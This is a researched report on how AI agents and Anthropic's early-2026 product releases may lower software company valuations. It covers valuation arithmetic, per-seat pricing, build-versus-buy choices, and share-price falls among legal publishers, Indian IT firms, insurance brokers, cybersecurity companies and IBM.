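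With the plugin, Anthropic was also offering lawyers its own product, so it appeared to be competing with companies such as Harvey, which bought its models and sold finished products to lawyers. Kozaris, Campbell and Kumaragamage (2026), in *AI and the legal profession*, an article from the law firm Allens, called the move one of the first signs that a major AI company saw the legal industry as a market to target explicitly. A commentary reposted by Practice Source described the plugin itself as rather modest, but described model makers as beginning to look like platform vendors.

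The 11 plugins touched other markets besides legal software, and Anthropic was releasing products quickly. Olson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity* that the company, which had a staff of roughly 2,000, said it had launched more than 30 products and features in January. Investors in sales or finance software companies could reasonably wonder when those companies would be affected too.

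This explains the reaction better than anything the legal plugin could do in February, though it cannot explain all of the selling. The newsletter writer Nate argued that the plugin gave investors a simple picture of a fear they already had, while software companies were also reporting disappointing results.

Because the plugins are text files, competitors can use them as easily as Anthropic can. On 24 February LexisNexis, one of the largest legal publishers, announced that it was integrating the legal plugin, Law Gazette reported. Anthropic named DocuSign and LegalZoom among its partners that day, and the chief executive of Thomson Reuters appeared on a customer panel at its event. Anthropic expanded further into legal work, as investors had feared, but much of what it added depended on existing suppliers. In May it released 12 more legal plugins and more than 20 connectors to software that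 lawyers already used. By then, according to Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), legal professionals had become Cowork's most engaged users among office workers.

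## How AI agents could reduce the value of a software company

Software shares could fall while earnings forecasts were at a record high because investors were mostly paying for cash they expected the companies to generate many years later. AI agents could lower the value investors place on that future cash long before they affect current profits.

### How slower growth lowers the price

Suppose a company will produce $1 billion of cash next year, and its investors require a 10% return, known as the discount rate. The steady-growth formula divides next year's cash flow by the discount rate minus the growth rate, so at 5% growth the company is worth $20 billion. If investors come to expect only 2% growth, its value falls by 37.5% to $12.5 billion ($1 billion ÷ 0.08), even though next year's cash flow is the same. If they expect 2.5%, its value falls by a third.

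| Expected growth | Value at a 10% discount rate | Value at an 11% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20.0 billion | $16.7 billion |
| 4% | $16.7 billion | $14.3 billion |
| 3% | $14.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2% | $12.5 billion | $11.1 billion |
| 0% | $10.0 billion | $9.1 billion |

Investors may also raise the discount rate when a company's future becomes harder to predict. If growth falls by one percentage point and the discount rate rises by one point, this company's value drops from $20 billion to $14.3 billion.

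A small yearly risk of ruin has a similar effect. Suppose growth stays at 5%, but in each year after the first there is a 3% chance that AI products wipe out the business. Expected cash flow then grows by only about 1.85% a year, and the company is worth $12.3 billion. An investor could therefore accept a price cut of more than a third and still think the company will probably survive the next ten years, since the chance of ruin in that time is about one in four.

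Such a disagreement takes a long time to settle from company results. In the second year, cash flow is $1.05 billion at 5% growth and $1.02 billion at 2%, a difference that one large contract could hide. Good sales in the months after February would be reassuring but could not rule out the slower growth rate.

The formula works only if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate, and when the two are close, a small change in either greatly changes the result. At 9% growth, the same company would be worth $100 billion. The formula also uses a constant growth rate forever, so it suits a mature company better than one whose growth is still slowing. It values the whole business, including the lenders' share. If this company had $5 billion of debt, its shareholders' part would fall by half, from $15 billion to $7.5 billion.

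Investors could think of several ways AI agents might slow a software company's growth. Forrester's *SaaS As We Know It Is Dead* lists fears that per-seat pricing would become obsolete, that startups would use AI to copy complex products, and that customers would get their agents from other suppliers. Customers might also write the software themselves.

### Fewer employees and fewer seats

An employer with 1,000 software seats at $100 per seat a month pays $1.2 million a year. If AI lets it manage with 20% fewer users, it pays for 800 seats, or $960,000 a year. To keep its revenue level, the supplier has to raise the monthly price to $125 a seat, an increase of 25%. The percentage increase is larger than the cut because it is spread over fewer seats. After a 30% cut the supplier would need to charge 43% more per seat, and after a 50% cut it would need to double the price.

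Bain gives a milder example, in which a customer buys 450 seats instead of 500 and has an agent do the remaining work. Raising the price per seat by 11% would make up the lost revenue. Bain thought such a cut would change the product's economics but that the product would survive. It also reported that some suppliers were already seeing slower seat growth as their customers became more efficient.

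Price rises make up for lost seats slowly. A supplier that raises prices by 5% at each yearly renewal, the most that HubSpot was adding in 2025, needs five renewals to make up for a 20% loss of seats. Its revenue from that customer is then about 2% higher than at the start, compared with 28% higher if the customer had kept all its seats.

Profit can fall much faster than revenue, because the supplier saves very little when it loses a seat. Take a company with $5 billion of revenue and Salesforce's margins, and so $1 billion of operating profit. If its revenue falls by a fifth, or $1 billion, it saves at most $220 million on delivering the service. To keep its profit margin at 20%, it would have to cut its spending on sales, research and administration by a fifth as well.

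But a single round of cuts does not lower growth permanently. If the company adjusts its costs, a one-time loss of 20% of seats lowers its value by 20%, and growth then resumes from the lower level. For changes in seat numbers alone to reduce the value from $20 billion to $12.5 billion, customers would have to keep removing seats every year, or stop adding them.

Employers have so far cut fewer jobs than they expected to. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Of these, 39% expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce in the coming year, up from 32% a year earlier. But the share reporting actual cuts was about half the share that had expected them in the previous survey. Firms that bill for labor are more directly exposed to such cuts.

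### Whether suppliers gave up seat pricing

A software supplier can protect itself by charging for usage or results instead of per user. Rocket Software, which serves banks, insurers and healthcare companies, already charges by usage. Its chief executive, Milan Shetti, said in *3 factors that will separate the ‘SaaSpocalypse’ winners from losers* (Brady, 2026) that companies with user-based pricing had "taken a hit" because the number of users falls when AI improves productivity.

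By September 2026, few established companies had fully followed that logic. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) recorded the public pricing of 75 products on 16 and 17 September. Of these, 52 were from the Forbes AI 50 (a list of prominent AI companies), 14 were cloud platforms, and 9 were chosen for their unusual pricing. Gupta also compiled a timeline of price announcements since 2023, covering ten established software companies, including Microsoft, Salesforce, Adobe and HubSpot.

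Most of the ten still sold subscriptions per user, or "seats", and had added AI charges on top. GitHub, for example, gives each Copilot subscriber a monthly allowance of "premium requests" and charges for any beyond it. Microsoft introduced its office Copilot in 2023 as an add-on for $30 per user per month, and by September 2026 it listed plans that included Copilot at $18 to $32 per user. Only Notion, which sells software for notes and documents, had moved an AI product from a flat fee to credits that customers use up, and it still sold seats.

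The newer AI companies had mostly avoided charging a simple fee per user. Of the 29 AI 50 products with visible prices, only one charged this way, while 16 combined a flat subscription with a usage limit.

Charging for results was rare outside customer service, where supplier and customer can both tell whether the software has resolved a complaint. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves, with a minimum of 50 a month. At that price, an agent would have to resolve about 101 conversations a month, or roughly five per working day, to replace the revenue from one lost $100-a-month seat. That looks achievable in a busy support department, but the supplier would make less profit than it did from the seat because it has to pay for the computing power used in each AI answer.

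Gupta's data cover list prices, but large customers usually negotiate their own contracts. Another 23 products in the AI 50 had no public price. Hybrid pricing is also hard to classify. A second person checked 11 of the products with visible prices and agreed with Gupta's classification of 8. Gupta works at Stripe, a payments and billing company, and left Stripe out of the sample.

The evidence shows that established suppliers had not abandoned per-seat pricing by September, but not how much revenue the new usage charges brought in. Suppliers had added these charges to protect themselves if customers cut seats, but most had not yet had to rely on them. Usage charges also vary from month to month, so a supplier that switches to them gives up some of the predictability that investors used to pay for.

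### Customers who build their own tools

A supplier that raises its price by 25% also gives customers a reason to look for alternatives, and coding agents have made it cheaper for them to write their own. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, set out the choice as a comparison of two costs over the same period:

- cost of buying = subscription + integration with other systems + administration + the cost of being locked in
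- cost of building = writing the software + checking it + moving data into it + hosting and maintenance + the expected cost of failures

A customer gains by building its own software when the total cost is lower than that of buying it, including things that are hard to price, such as convenience and trust. The customer only has to replace the features it uses. A department that uses an image editor only to crop pictures and remove backgrounds needs a tool that does those two things.

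Agents mainly reduce the cost of writing software, which is the smaller part of its total cost. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) cites a common estimate that 60–80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after the first version. Suppose the employer with 1,000 seats could once have built and run its own system for $5 million over three years, compared with $3.6 million in subscriptions, and that agents now cut the cost of writing it by 90% but leave upkeep unchanged. Building and running the system would now cost $3.2 million if upkeep was 60% of the original total, which is less than the subscriptions, but $4.1 million if upkeep was 80%, which is more.

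The maintenance estimate comes from books published between 1980 and 2002. Agents can also fix bugs and update code, so maintenance should become cheaper, though Klotz expects people to keep doing much of the security and quality work.

Klotz's paper is a conceptual analysis, without survey data, of seven factors, including cost, speed, lock-in and the customer's own skills. Its strongest arguments for buying software rather than building it are compliance and liability. Established suppliers have spent years obtaining the certificates that banks and makers of medical devices need. If a homemade program fails, the company that built it bears the loss, because suppliers of AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for the code. Klotz also cites a 2024 finding that more than 62% of AI-generated programs had exploitable security flaws, but the models tested are now very old.

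Klotz concludes that building software rather than buying it makes most sense for simple utilities and for custom programs that set a company apart from its competitors. Buying mostly remains the better choice for regulated and critical systems, such as core banking software. Large suppliers would then keep selling their main products but have fewer chances to sell extras.

Three surveys asked about customers' actual decisions. Malo and colleagues take their baseline from the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of 13,338 respondents who build software in-house, 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors. Far more were writing small scripts (77.3%) or internal tools for their team (63%). The McKinsey survey asked people at organizations that regularly use AI whether their organization had chosen not to buy a piece of software because it could build the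 functions itself. Retool (2026), which sells a platform for building internal tools, surveyed its own customers and other builders.

| Survey | Who answered | Share | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, in Malo and colleagues | 13,338 people who build software in-house | 18.6% | They were replacing paid vendors |
| McKinsey, by Tinkoff and colleagues | People at organizations that regularly use AI | 32% | Their organization had skipped at least one purchase |
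| Retool | 817 Retool customers and builders | 35% | Their team had replaced at least one SaaS tool |

The percentages do not show a trend, because each survey used a different question and a different group of respondents. Retool's figure is probably too high for companies in general, because its respondents had already chosen to build software. The 18.6% is a share of people who build software, so the share of all software buyers replacing a vendor could be much lower. None of the surveys measured how much money suppliers lost.

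The McKinsey result is the most relevant to growth, because a customer that decides against an extra product has not cancelled anything. The supplier's gross retention therefore stays high while its net retention falls. Compliance seems to have been less of an obstacle than Klotz's argument implies, since 39% of respondents at healthcare providers and insurers reported a skipped purchase, close to the 41% in technology. However, there were only 47 healthcare respondents, and the survey would count a skipped scheduling tool the same as a skipped patient-records system.

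National statistics show no shift from buying software to writing it in-house. According to Malo and colleagues, the software that US companies write for themselves fell from 14% of software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. These figures end before the selloff. They also value in-house software by developers' pay, so the in-house figure would not rise if a team used agents to write twice as much software for the same pay.

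Customers can benefit from AI coding without writing any software. If a supplier believes a customer could build a replacement, the customer can ask for a lower price at renewal. Malo and colleagues expect this pressure on prices to come before many cancellations.

### Cheaper new competitors

Startups can use the same coding agents to copy an existing product and sell it for less. The high margins of established suppliers leave room to undercut them. At Salesforce's gross margin of 78%, a $100 seat costs about $22 to deliver. A startup with the same delivery cost could charge $50 and have $28 left for its other expenses. Bain points out that many AI startups rely on investors' money, so they could charge even less for a while. An established supplier then has to cut its price or risk losing customers.

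AI has made software quicker to write. Between 30 September and 7 October 2026, the developers of an open-source project called Craft started 12 programs meant to replace products such as Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD. Malo and colleagues counted 2.6 million lines of code after 12 days. The typical program was 50% ready for real work, according to the project's own plans, and none had got beyond an early test version.

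Finding users has been harder. Malo and colleagues cite research by Demirer and others that found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. Their own search found up to 575 open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products. AppFlowy, an alternative to Notion, had only 2.4% as many yearly installations as Notion through Homebrew, a service for installing software on Macs. Bruno, an alternative to Postman, a tool for testing connections between programs, had 54% as many installations as Postman. But Bruno is older than ChatGPT, and Postman's installations were also growing.

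Writing code is a fairly small part of a software company's spending. Salesforce, for example, spends more than twice as much on sales and marketing as on research. A startup that writes its product almost for free still has to persuade companies to trust it with their records. Customers told Bain that they would rather buy AI products from their existing suppliers, which they consider secure and likely to last. Bain added that most of those suppliers had yet to offer anything compelling.

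Switching costs also protect existing suppliers, though agents may reduce those costs. Klein and Wieczorek argue in *The Headless Firm* (2026) that agents can write the code needed to connect programs and move data between systems. That would remove some of the technical work of leaving a supplier. Retraining staff and checking that years of records arrived intact would still take time.

Forrester expects the greatest harm to general-purpose products that do one job and are easy to replace. It thinks specialist suppliers with their own data, such as Epic in medical records, have a better chance. It also cites a forecast that worldwide SaaS spending will rise from $318 billion in 2025 to $576 billion in 2029, or about 16% a year. Even if the forecast is right, the companies whose shares investors sold in February could lose much of that growth to newer companies.

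### Agents as the interface

A software company could also lose much of its value while keeping its customers. An employee who wants to know which clients are due for renewal currently opens Salesforce. The employee can instead ask an agent such as Claude Cowork to fetch the records and draft the emails. The customer still needs the database, but fewer employees need to open the program. Salesforce would then sell fewer seats and have fewer chances to interest users in its own AI products. The agent's supplier would be in a better position to charge for the work.

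Klein and Wieczorek describe an extreme version of this arrangement. Each user has a personal interface that AI generates on demand, specialized agents compete to do the work, and a shared technical standard connects everything. Twenty programs that all exchange data need up to 190 separate connections without a standard, but only 20 with one. The standard makes it cheap to add or replace a program, so no supplier can charge much for its product's connections to other programs.

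The model is theoretical, and it was written by founders of a company that builds this kind of infrastructure. They expect it to work only where knowledge changes quickly, standards are achievable and a company can replace its main record-keeping system cheaply. Many of the largest software companies sell these record-keeping systems, which are expensive to replace. The model also fails if checking the agents' work becomes much harder as more of them take part in a task, or if one company gains control of the standard.

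Software suppliers hold the data, so they can charge outside agents for access or limit what the agents may read. Brady doubts that any company is eager to hand its payroll to an AI model, and suggests that Workday may be safer than investors thought. Bain judged that most record-keeping systems still had strong defenses.

Suppliers have limited control over access, however. Malo and colleagues note that agents can now operate a program through its ordinary screen, with a mouse and keyboard. A supplier that closes its official connections may therefore only slow agents down, and it would annoy customers who want to use them. Forrester warns that even suppliers that rebuild their products around AI could lose their direct relationship with users as people come to use those products through other companies' agent systems.

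### Jensen Huang's reply

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, thought agents would have the opposite effect to the one investors feared. In the week of the selloff he called the idea that AI would replace software tools "the most illogical thing in the world". He asked whether a person or robot would "use tools or reinvent tools", according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia's Huang shrugs off fears AI could replace software tools*.

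Huang made the argument most fully in April, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Software sales have always depended on the number of people who can use the software, but agents are also users, and they could soon far outnumber employees. Huang's example was Synopsys, whose programs help engineers design chips. A chip company can explore only as many designs as its engineers have time for. If each engineer directs a group of agents, the company can explore many more, and every agent needs a copy of the design tools. Huang expected the number of copies in use to "skyrocket" (Patel, *Jensen Huang*).

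Huang's argument is a serious answer to the fear of seat loss. In the earlier example, the employer keeps 800 of its 1,000 users, and the supplier loses $20,000 a month. If each remaining employee runs five agents, charging $5 a month for each of the 4,000 agents would restore the lost revenue, and any agent revenue above that would be growth. The argument also applies to the threat from homemade software, because there is little reason for an agent to spend time and computing power writing a new program when it can use a tested one, unless the tested one is very expensive.

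But Huang told Patel that the boom had not happened yet because agents were not good enough at using the tools. He also said that, instead of making tools, some software companies sell systems that set out the steps of a company's work. In June he added that suppliers must present their software in a form agents can use, according to Business Insider's *Jensen Huang Says Now Is an ‘Incredible Time’* (2026).

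Nvidia gains if Huang is right that agents will use many software tools, since such agents need many chips. At a ServiceNow event in May, he said computing needs had increased 1,000% over the generative AI of two years earlier (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia's interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but the argument is mostly about how much software the agents will use, and investors care about who gets paid for it. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* included a similar objection, that agents could use business software all day without the largest sellers of record-keeping software growing any faster.

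Synopsys is a favorable example because its programs do difficult calculations that an agent cannot easily do without them. A customer database mostly stores and retrieves records, and one agent can finish in seconds a search that used to take several employees an afternoon. The database supplier would need customers to accept a separate charge for agents. If they refused, the 4,000 agents would add to its computing costs and bring in no revenue.

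## How the selling spread to legal, data, consulting and Indian IT firms

Many of the companies whose shares fell furthest on 3 February sell legal information, market data or advertising campaigns, rather than renting out software as Salesforce and Adobe do. Shares in Indian IT companies, which sell engineers' time, fell the next day. Over the following three weeks investors also sold shares in insurance brokers, wealth managers, cybersecurity companies and IBM, often after a single announcement.

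### Legal publishers

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions and other legal material, and CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers. Its shares lost 15.83% on 3 February, their largest one-day fall on record, according to Gold and Towfighi in *Anthropic's new AI tool sends shudders through software stocks*. The often-quoted figure of 18% is from earlier in the trading day.

Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reports most of the other falls in the table. The figure for London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) is from the technology news site DIGIT.

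| Company | What it mainly sells | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Standard legal documents and company registration | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal and tax information, software and news | 15.8% |
| RELX, owner of LexisNexis | Legal, scientific and risk data | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal, tax and medical information | About 13% |
| LSEG | Market data and stock-exchange services | 13% |
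| Omnicom | Advertising campaigns | 11.2% |
| FactSet | Financial data and analysis tools | 10.5% |
| Publicis | Advertising campaigns | More than 9% |
| Morningstar | Investment research and fund ratings | 9% |

Anthropic's legal plugin competed with the publishers' software more than with their databases. Thomson Reuters was counting on that software for growth and expected to spend more than $200 million on generative AI in 2026, according to Morningstar. Morgan Stanley analysts wrote that most investors they had spoken to doubted the company's legal business could keep growing as fast while competing with specialized AI tools.

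Slower expected growth could justify those investors' selling even if they expected customers to stay. At a 10% discount rate, lowering expected annual growth from 5% to 4% cuts a company's value by about 17%, slightly more than Thomson Reuters lost that day.

RELX fell 14%, more than its legal business alone would seem to justify. Legal is the third-largest of its four divisions (Stonor, 2026, *RELX, Wolters Kluwer Shares Plunge on AI Competition Fears*), so it can be at most a third of the company. Even if it were a full third, it would have had to lose more than 40% of its value to account for the whole fall. Investors probably marked down the scientific and risk businesses as well.

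LegalZoom fell the most, although it mostly serves individuals and small businesses and Anthropic had built the plugin for in-house legal teams. But LegalZoom's products are simple. Vasant Dhar, a data science professor at New York University, called basic legal services "low-hanging fruit" in an interview for Zahn's *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (2026).

Thomson Reuters' shares had been falling long before the plugin. They lost about 22% in 2025 and, by Reuters' figures, roughly another 18% in January 2026.

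### Financial data and advertising

FactSet sells analysts subscriptions to company and market data and tools for working with it. An agent can build a spreadsheet from public company filings, but it cannot produce live prices or a database that someone else has collected and licensed. Agents therefore mainly threaten FactSet's tools and the number of analysts who need their own access. On 24 February, Anthropic connected Cowork to products from FactSet and other companies, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, making FactSet a source of data for the agent.

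Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the fund manager Schroders, told Reuters that these companies were losing a "visibility premium", the higher price investors had paid for predictable revenue. He said faster progress in AI made long-term valuations harder to defend.

Advertising groups plan campaigns, make advertisements and buy advertising space. An AI agent could draft text and analyze results, but it would not have an agency's bargaining power when buying space. Publicis reported its annual results on 3 February and set aside about €900 million for acquisitions, so its fall was not a response to Anthropic alone. Snap fell 8.4% that day and Pinterest 5.6%, although both sell advertising space, which AI agents do not replace.

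### Indian IT firms, consultancies and billing by the hour

Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys write, test and maintain software for companies abroad, mainly with engineers in India. Consultancies such as Accenture do similar work. Clients commonly pay for each hour an engineer works, so a tool that saves hours reduces the supplier's revenue.

Suppose a client pays $30 an hour for each of 100 engineers, who each work 160 hours a month. Each engineer costs the supplier $20 an hour. AI then lets the team do the same work in 25% fewer hours.

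| Monthly position | Hours | Revenue | Staff cost | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 16,000 | $480,000 | $320,000 | $160,000 |
| After AI, spare engineers move to other clients | 12,000 | $360,000 | $240,000 | $120,000 |
| After AI, spare engineers stay on the payroll without work | 12,000 | $360,000 | $320,000 | $40,000 |
| After AI, fixed-price contract, spare engineers move | 12,000 | $480,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |

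In both cases where the client pays by the hour, revenue falls by a quarter. Profit also falls by a quarter if the firm cuts its costs to match, and by three-quarters if it doesn't. Unlike a software company that loses seats, an IT services firm can make those cuts by finding other work for its engineers or letting them go. Under a fixed price, profit rises instead, because the supplier keeps the whole saving until the contract comes up for renewal and the client asks for a share.

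Indian IT shares fell the day after the selling in London and New York. The ten-company Nifty IT index closed 5.87% lower on 4 February, according to Capital Market's *Quick Wrap* (2026). Infosys lost 7.26% and TCS 7.01%, while the broader Nifty 50 rose slightly. During trading that day, all ten members of the IT index were down and it was heading for its worst day since May 2022, according to Reuters' *Indian tech stocks slump as Anthropic's AI tool raises global staffing concerns* (2026).

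Sethuraman (2026) reported that by Friday the Nifty IT index had lost 6.4% for the week, or about 1.51 trillion rupees of market value. It reached a four-month low the following Thursday. Infinity Compliance's *Nifty IT slides to four-month low* (2026) also attributes that fall to fading hopes of a US interest-rate cut.

The industry argues that AI also creates work. A bank that wants to use Claude has to connect it to old systems, control what it may read and check what it produces, and many companies would pay a services firm to do this. Infosys, Accenture, Deloitte and PwC were among the firms helping clients use Claude to find and fix security flaws, according to SecurityWeek. In its outlook for 2027, the investment bank Nomura expects AI companies to need IT services firms to get their products into commercial use, and thinks AI will probably add to the sector's growth, as Moneycontrol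 Hindi's *AI से IT कंपनियों को खतरा नहीं* (2026) reported on 1 December.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much new work suppliers get. The supplier in the example would need 4,000 hours of new work every month to replace the hours AI saved its client, and more as the tools improved. If AI also speeds up the integration work, that work will take fewer hours too. Nomura's view is a forecast, not evidence that new work has already replaced the old.

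Indian IT shares lost far more in the four months after 4 February than on the day itself. On 8 June the Nifty IT index stood at 28,712, down 24% for the year, according to Business Today's *TCS, HCL Tech, Infosys, Wipro among top IT losers* (2026). That was 21% below its 4 February close. At the start of July, TCS, Infosys and Tech Mahindra were near their lowest prices in a year, according to Business Today's *IT stocks set for worst performance in 18 years* (2026).

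The index then rose 18.06% in October, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3% (EconoTimes, *Nifty AI Catalysts Fell 3.79% in October 2026*, 2026). Dhruvaraj linked the move to rising debt at US technology companies and doubts about the return on their AI spending (*Global sell-off in AI stocks over ROI concerns*, 2026). Indian newspapers call this the "reverse AI trade", in which investors buy Indian IT shares when they lose confidence in AI companies. TCS and Infosys each gained more than 2% in one such session in late November (Business Today, *TCS, Infosys, Mphasis shares climb as IT stocks see selective buying*, 2026).

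This kind of rally is weak evidence of whether clients are buying more hours. Some shares also remained well below their February prices. HCL Technologies traded at 1,432 rupees on 4 December, according to Business Today's *Nasdaq futures tumble! Will domestic IT stocks gain?* (2026), about 12% below its price of 1,622.30 rupees on 4 February, after that day's fall (Mudgill, *Anthropic AI tool*, 2026).

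### Insurance brokers and wealth managers

Insurance brokers find cover for clients and earn a commission or a fee. On Monday 9 February, shares in three brokers fell sharply: Willis Towers Watson lost 12%, its worst day since November 2008, Arthur J. Gallagher lost 9.9%, and Aon lost 9.3%. Hughes (2026), in *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears*, attributed the selling to an app from Insurify, an online insurance marketplace, that lets people compare car insurance inside ChatGPT.

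News of the app had come out on 3 February, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Disruption* (2026), six days before the shares fell, so the timing fits poorly with the app having caused the fall. A second app may have contributed. OpenAI had approved the Spanish insurer Tuio to give personalized home-insurance quotes in ChatGPT. But Tuio's app was not available in the United States, and neither app let users buy a policy inside ChatGPT, according to Divine's *Stock Shock*.

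Large brokers also earn most of their money by arranging complicated cover for businesses. Gallagher told investors in March that it had found about $200 million of premiums more open to AI competition. Tracy Dolin-Benguigui, an analyst at Wolfe Research, put this at around 1% of the company's revenue. Losing all of it would justify only a small part of a 9.9% fall in the share price, so shareholders who sold for good reason must have feared for the commercial business too.

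Raphaël Vullierme, whose company built the technology behind Tuio's app, told Divine that a buyer's agent can already negotiate a custom policy with an insurer's agent, and that within ten years AI will be able to match businesses with insurers. He has an interest in that outcome, but he also said that ChatGPT was bad at suggesting the app that had alarmed investors, so users had to install it or ask for it by name.

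Meyer Shields, an analyst at Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, had heard similar predictions when the internet arrived. He estimates that US households still buy less than 10% of their home insurance without an agent. Investors had not accepted this argument by 17 April, when Willis Towers Watson, Gallagher, Aon and three other brokers still traded below their 6 February prices, while the S&P 500 had risen 2.8% over the same period.

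Shares in wealth managers fell the day after the brokers' shares. These firms manage savings and give financial advice, usually for a percentage of the client's money. Altruist, a company that holds client assets for independent advisers, had added tax planning to its AI product, Hazel. Charles Schwab fell 7.4%, LPL Financial 8.3% and Raymond James 8.75%, according to Lex, in *AI*. European wealth managers followed on 11 February, The Edge Singapore reported.

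The tool prepares tax strategies for advisers to use with clients, so it saves advisers time but does not replace them. It could still hurt established firms if competitors used the time saved to lower their fees. Altruist's founder, Jason Wenk, said the tool would make average advice "a lot harder to justify". DWealth News' *Advisor Tech Talk (Week of 2/17/26)* (2026) put the day's losses at more than $20 billion, but reported that other companies had sold advisers similar tools for years. Devin Ryan, an analyst at Citizens, saw little that was fundamentally new and blamed "market fragility", according to iTiger's *Wealth Management Stocks Take a Hit. Blame AI*.

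Freight brokers' shares fell next, after an announcement from Algorhythm Holdings, a company worth about $6 million that had recently sold karaoke machines. RXO fell 20% and C.H. Robinson nearly 15%. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, quoted in Zaruko's *The "AI Scare Trade"*, said that Algorhythm had "helped wipe tens of billions off logistics stocks".

### Cybersecurity firms after Claude Code Security

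On 20 February Anthropic released Claude Code Security, a tool that looks for security flaws in a program's source code. It traces how data moves through the program and how its parts interact, whereas ordinary scanners compare code with a list of known mistakes. It then tries to disprove each of its findings, rates the severity of those it cannot disprove and proposes fixes, which a developer has to approve. Anthropic offered it only as a limited preview for business customers, according to Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026). Anthropic's staff had already used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 flaws in widely used open-source software.

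CrowdStrike closed down almost 8% that Friday and Cloudflare just over 8%, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. On Monday CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler each lost around 11%, according to *AI-Driven Code Analysis* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. New US tariffs also pushed the market down on Monday, so Friday's falls better show how investors responded to the tool.

Most of these companies do a different job from the tool. CrowdStrike monitors running computers for signs of an intruder, and Okta, whose shares fell more than 9% on Friday, controls who can log in. A company with perfect code would still need both, because attackers also use stolen passwords and badly configured systems. Barclays analysts said the selling "seems incongruent" and that the tool did not compete with any company they covered, according to Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security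 Stocks Fall* (2026).

JFrog was more exposed because it manages and checks software components before release. It lost nearly a quarter of its value on Friday. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* called that fall the clearest signal and described the market's reaction as both accurate and overreaching. CSIS names Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck as the companies whose main business the tool could damage most. All four were privately owned, so investors who wanted to bet against code scanning had few suitable shares to sell.

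Google's CodeMender and OpenAI's Aardvark already did work similar to the tool's. Better tools for finding flaws can also help attackers, which gives customers a reason to spend more on defense. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne later built a newer Claude model into their products, and cybersecurity shares rose later in the year.

### IBM and the COBOL announcement

IBM's shares fell 13.2% on 23 February after a blog post rather than a new product. Banks, insurers and governments run old programs written in COBOL on IBM's large mainframe computers. Few programmers still understand this code, and moving it elsewhere has meant paying consultants for years of work. IBM earns money from the mainframes, the software on them and consulting.

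Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) described how Claude Code could shorten such a project to "quarters instead of years":

1. Claude reads all the code and maps how the programs depend on one another, including links through shared files that ordinary tools miss.
2. It documents what each process does and marks the parts that are risky to change.
3. The customer's engineers decide what to move first and what the new system should look like.
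4. Claude translates one part at a time into a newer language, and tests check that it gives the same results as the original.
5. The old and new versions run side by side until the engineers trust the new one.

The first two steps account for most of consultants' billed hours, which explains why Accenture and Cognizant also fell, as Tech Newsday's *IBM stock drops as Anthropic targets COBOL consulting with new AI tool* (2026) reported. For IBM, the larger risk is that cheaper translation prompts customers to leave its mainframes.

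Rob Thomas, who runs IBM's software business, replied that translating code "captures almost none of the actual complexity". He argued that mainframes process transactions quickly because IBM designed the hardware and software together, and that new code does not reproduce that. He added that 40% of COBOL does not run on mainframes, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization*. His argument about speed is a good one for a bank that needs fast transactions, but weaker for a customer that stayed only because leaving was too expensive. Brian Klingbeil of Ensono, an IT services company, argued in remarks quoted by CIO Dive that AI could also help such a customer stay, by explaining old code that its staff no longer understand.

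The method was already in use by February. Morgan Stanley had modernized more than 17 million lines of COBOL and other code with its own tool. Thoughtworks, the consultancy that published *Claude Code and COBOL modernization*, had been using AI on such projects for 18 months. Anthropic had already published a guide to modernizing old code that mentions Claude Opus 4.1, a much earlier model.

IBM's shares were down 27% for February after Monday's fall (Vlastelica, 2026, *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*), so they had also lost about 16% that month before the post.

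### Proprietary data and liability as defenses

Gold and Towfighi reported that Nick Dempsey, who covers media companies at Barclays, doubted that general AI models could replace industry-specific expertise. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026) likewise saw no good reason to sell shares in the owners of legal data. The data are less exclusive than this suggests, because US court decisions are public. The summaries, classification and commentary that Westlaw's editors add are the main parts a competitor cannot copy.

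Lawyers have a reason to keep paying for that material because they must answer to the court if they cite a case that an AI model invented, so they need a source they trust to check citations. This protects the database more than the contract-review software, since a lawyer can check a draft contract against the client's preferences without Westlaw.

AI companies also pay to use some publishers' material. Revenue at Thomson Reuters' news division rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026, helped by licenses to train AI on its news, according to trend.at's *Thomson Reuters Umsatz steigt um 10 Prozent* (2026). But the increase was only $25 million, and the company's total revenue that quarter was $1.83 billion. News licenses are also weak evidence about legal data, because a publisher that licensed its whole legal database for training could be helping a future competitor. Thomson Reuters also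 relies on AI companies, because its CoCounsel product uses models from OpenAI and other suppliers, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders*.

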